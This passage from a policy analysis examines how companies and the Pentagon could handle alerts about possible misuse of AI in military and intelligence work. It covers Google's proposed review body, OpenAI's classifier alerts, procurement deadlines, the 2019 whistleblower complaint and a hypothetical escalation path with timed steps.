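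If Google's monitoring caught the Ohio searches, the people who run the company would be told under these rules, but the draft does not require anyone to tell an inspector general, Congress or a court. A company lawyer would attend every discussion so that the company could keep the body's papers out of lawsuits but still release them when they helped its defence. Turner presents this as a selling point to executives, who might worry about a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. A court might not accept the secrecy, since a lawyer's presence does not automatically make a business discussion privileged. If a court did accept it, people in Ohio who sued over the searches could not obtain the company's own finding that the searches broke its rules.

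### Secret contracts under Turner's rules

Two or three members of the body would hold top-secret clearances. They would read the classified details of a deployment and give their colleagues an unclassified summary of whether it met the standards and why. If the others doubted the summary, a majority could bring in a second cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company. The body would always have to know that a contract existed, which agency had signed it and its stated purpose. The annual report would include the number of cases in which secrecy had prevented the full body from making its own assessment.

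Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify the summaries because they are the company's opinions about its own products. This is the weakest claim in the document. Cleared employees must protect classified information no matter who writes it down, and a sentence such as "the targeting system in this contract fails the standard" could reveal such information. In case of a dispute, Turner would have the company pay for an outside lawyer, and the member's duty to report would lapse only if that lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk. A member who reported would be relying on a private lawyer's opinion, and the government could still withdraw their clearance or prosecute them.

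Employees who worked on a classified programme could report suspected violations to cleared staff or a cleared member of the body, with the same protection against retaliation as its members. That protection covers pay, promotion and assignments within the company, but it can't stop the government from revoking a clearance.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* objects more broadly to escalation paths run by vendors. It argues that companies are badly placed to police governments, in part because contracts often forbid them to keep any of the customer's data. Turner answers that a company should refuse a contract if secrecy would prevent it from monitoring and suspending use of its AI. His position is consistent, but Anthropic was expelled for insisting on much less, and Turner himself expected the Pentagon not to want any terms.

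### Whether informing employees can enforce anything

The main penalty in Turner's plan is that colleagues find out. The annual report would give them numbers, but not contract names or the reasons for decisions. An employee assigned to a deployment could also ask for its status and get an answer within ten business days. If leaders had overridden a finding against the deployment, the company could not force that employee to keep working on it. This right has more force than the report because enough refusals from people with rare skills could delay a project.

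Knowledge alone did not enable Google's employees to stop the Pentagon contract. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reports that more than 600 of them signed an open letter against it, that Google signed the contract anyway, and that Turner was the only person to have resigned over it so far. By the same account, Jeff Dean did more than almost anyone else to resist but did not use his full leverage. As Google's chief scientist, Dean is the executive who would have received the Review Body's findings.

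Employees had more success in 2018, when thousands protested against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Turner drafted his plan with this history in mind. Before anyone could weaken or dissolve the body, employees would have to receive 30 days' notice that disclosed any unresolved findings.

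Two protests at one company are not enough evidence to explain why one worked and the other failed. In both, employees had power only because they might leave, and in 2026 hardly any left. An annual count of overrides would help employees decide whether to stay. But it would reach them up to a year after an unlawful search, and they would still have to be willing to act on it.

### Deadlines that bind the vendor

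The Pentagon can write an enforceable procedure, and has already written one for its suppliers. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, the Department's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders guidance on "unbiased AI" dated October 20. The guidance carries out a 2025 Trump order requiring language models bought by the government to be truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". Tenaglia supplied templates for choosing which documents to demand, inviting bids and writing the contract.

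The underlying instructions come from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test results; user guides; and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, an agency may also ask which outputs the vendor's safety filters restrict and whether a reseller has added its own classifiers.

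MeriTalk reported that if the Department thinks an answer breaks the rules, it can send the vendor a written notice, and the vendor has 15 business days to respond. The contract should treat compliance as a material term. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the government can end the contract for default. This procedure has a trigger, a recipient, a deadline, a written record and a penalty.

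Enforcement may still vary because each part of the Department can adapt the templates. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and discourage smaller companies from bidding.

OMB's requirements do not apply to national security systems, a legal category including classified networks and many systems used for intelligence and military command. OMB only encourages agencies to follow them there "to the extent practicable". Tenaglia could have gone further for the Pentagon, but neither Harper nor MeriTalk reports that he did, and The Vanguard USA noted that the question was open. The guidance is mandatory for ordinary office systems, but no public evidence shows that it is mandatory on the networks where OpenAI's red lines matter most.

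Civilian contracts set even shorter deadlines for vendors. Under the GSA clause that took effect on October 19, a company must tell the government within 72 hours of learning that it has materially violated the clause, MeriTalk reported. After a security incident affecting government data, it must also send daily updates until it has solved the problem.

### What binds the customer

If the October guidance covers a system, an analyst who gets a politically slanted answer from it can trigger a 15-day deadline for OpenAI. But no published term lets an OpenAI engineer impose a deadline on the command after an alert about the analyst.

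The Department's Directive 5148.13 requires personnel to report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning one that may break the law or Department policy, and to report the most serious cases immediately. The Ohio searches might well fall under this rule, but a report depends on someone in or near the unit recognising the problem and calling the work an intelligence activity. A vendor's alert does not start the procedure, and the vendor has no right to learn the outcome.

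The Department's rules specifically for AI are softer. In 2021 it issued six principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the principles are in a memo and are "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had only three of its ten posts filled in February.

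By contrast, vendors must accept "any lawful use", which *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. A 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, it orders officials to write a new policy for national security systems and to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also orders them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The new policy could set deadlines for military users too, but the order to end contracts applies only to companies.

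### A secret complaint that arrived late

Turner modelled his short deadlines on the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act lets staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors send Congress a classified complaint about an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency, or the director of national intelligence, then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

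The best-known test of the procedure began on August 12, 2019, when an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent, and met his deadline by sending it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire missed his own deadline of September 2 because he had consulted the White House and the Justice Department. The department's Office of Legal Counsel then concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" under the act, so Maguire did not have to forward it.

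On September 9, Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, though he could not reveal its contents. They received it on September 25, after a subpoena and intense public pressure. The process took 44 days, though the act allowed 21. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The channel eventually worked, and Congress learned that something was wrong without a leak of classified material. But the complaint stalled when it had to go through an official who served the person it named, and government lawyers could reinterpret the conditions for sending it to Congress after it had been filed. A complaint against a president is an extreme case. One about an Army command might meet less resistance, but it would also attract much less of the publicity that got this one moving again. A better design would let the inspector general send a credible complaint to Congress without anyone's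 permission.

An OpenAI engineer might not be able to use this channel, because the act covers the intelligence agencies and their contractors, and OpenAI's agreement excludes the Department's intelligence agencies. An engineer at a regional command could still approach the Pentagon's inspector general, but the act would not guarantee that a credible complaint reaches Congress by a fixed date.

### The same alerts under two sets of rules

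Suppose an analyst at a regional command works through the Ohio file with 20 requests a day, asking where particular residents go and whom they meet. OpenAI's classifier flags five of Monday morning's requests but does not block them. The table traces the alerts based only on what OpenAI and the Department have published.

| When | What happens | Who knows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The system raises a fifth alert | Possibly a cleared OpenAI employee | Nobody has to decide anything |
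| No published deadline | The employee asks the command about the data | The employee and the command | The command decides how much to disclose |
| No published deadline | OpenAI works with the Department to correct any violation | A few cleared people at OpenAI, and Department officials | The Department decides whether the searches are lawful |
| No published deadline | OpenAI considers ending the agreement | OpenAI's leaders, some of whom may be unable to read the prompts | OpenAI, which could owe damages if a court disagrees |

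The analyst can keep working during the discussions. If they last eight weeks, the analyst would make 800 requests in that time. The blacked-out oversight section may contain better terms, including a right to suspend one user, but outsiders can't rely on that.

The second table adds an invented path with all seven parts. It centers on a duty officer in the Department's intelligence oversight office, who has the right clearance and does not answer to the command. The deadlines for the inspector general and for notifying Congress come from the whistleblower act.

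| When | What happens | Who knows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The fifth alert blocks the account from bulk personal data and preserves the log | The duty officer, a cleared OpenAI reviewer and the commander | Nobody needs to, because both sides agreed the trigger in advance |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The pause is confirmed or lifted after a first look at the prompts | The same people | The duty officer |
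| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The command hands over the purchase record and a written legal justification | The command's lawyer as well | The commander, who signs the justification |
| Thursday | The case is closed as a false alarm or goes to the inspector general | The inspector general, if there is a case | The duty officer, in writing |
| Day 14 | The command or the reviewer gets a ruling on any appeal | A cleared panel outside the command | The panel |
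| Day 17 | The investigation reaches a view on whether the complaint is credible | The inspector general's staff | The inspector general |
| Day 24 | A credible complaint goes to Congress | Cleared members and staff of the relevant committees | The inspector general, without the Secretary's approval |

The analyst gets through five flagged requests, and perhaps a few the classifier missed, before the pause. If the purchase record shows the phones belong to sailors in a foreign port, the officer can restore access on Tuesday afternoon and mark the file as checked, so later alerts about it do not cause another pause. The analyst would lose a little over a day to the mistaken pause. In an emergency, the commander could lift the pause immediately and answer for it afterwards.

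This path would need a sizable staff. On the hypothetical network described earlier, 58 accounts a day reached five alerts. If each account took two hours to check, the office would need about 15 people working eight-hour days. Most of those accounts belonged to analysts who lawfully study foreign location data, so the workload should fall once the office has checked the files they use regularly.

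The duty officer would need new authority as well, because the inspector general can only recommend changes and the vendor may not control the servers. The officer and the panel members would also need protection against dismissal. Otherwise the Secretary could replace them during the 24 days, much as Trump removed Atkinson after the complaint reached Congress.

The duty officer would also have to block the file in every model the command uses, but OpenAI's contract cannot give anyone the power to block it in competitors' models. The Department could grant that power by directive, or Congress could by statute.
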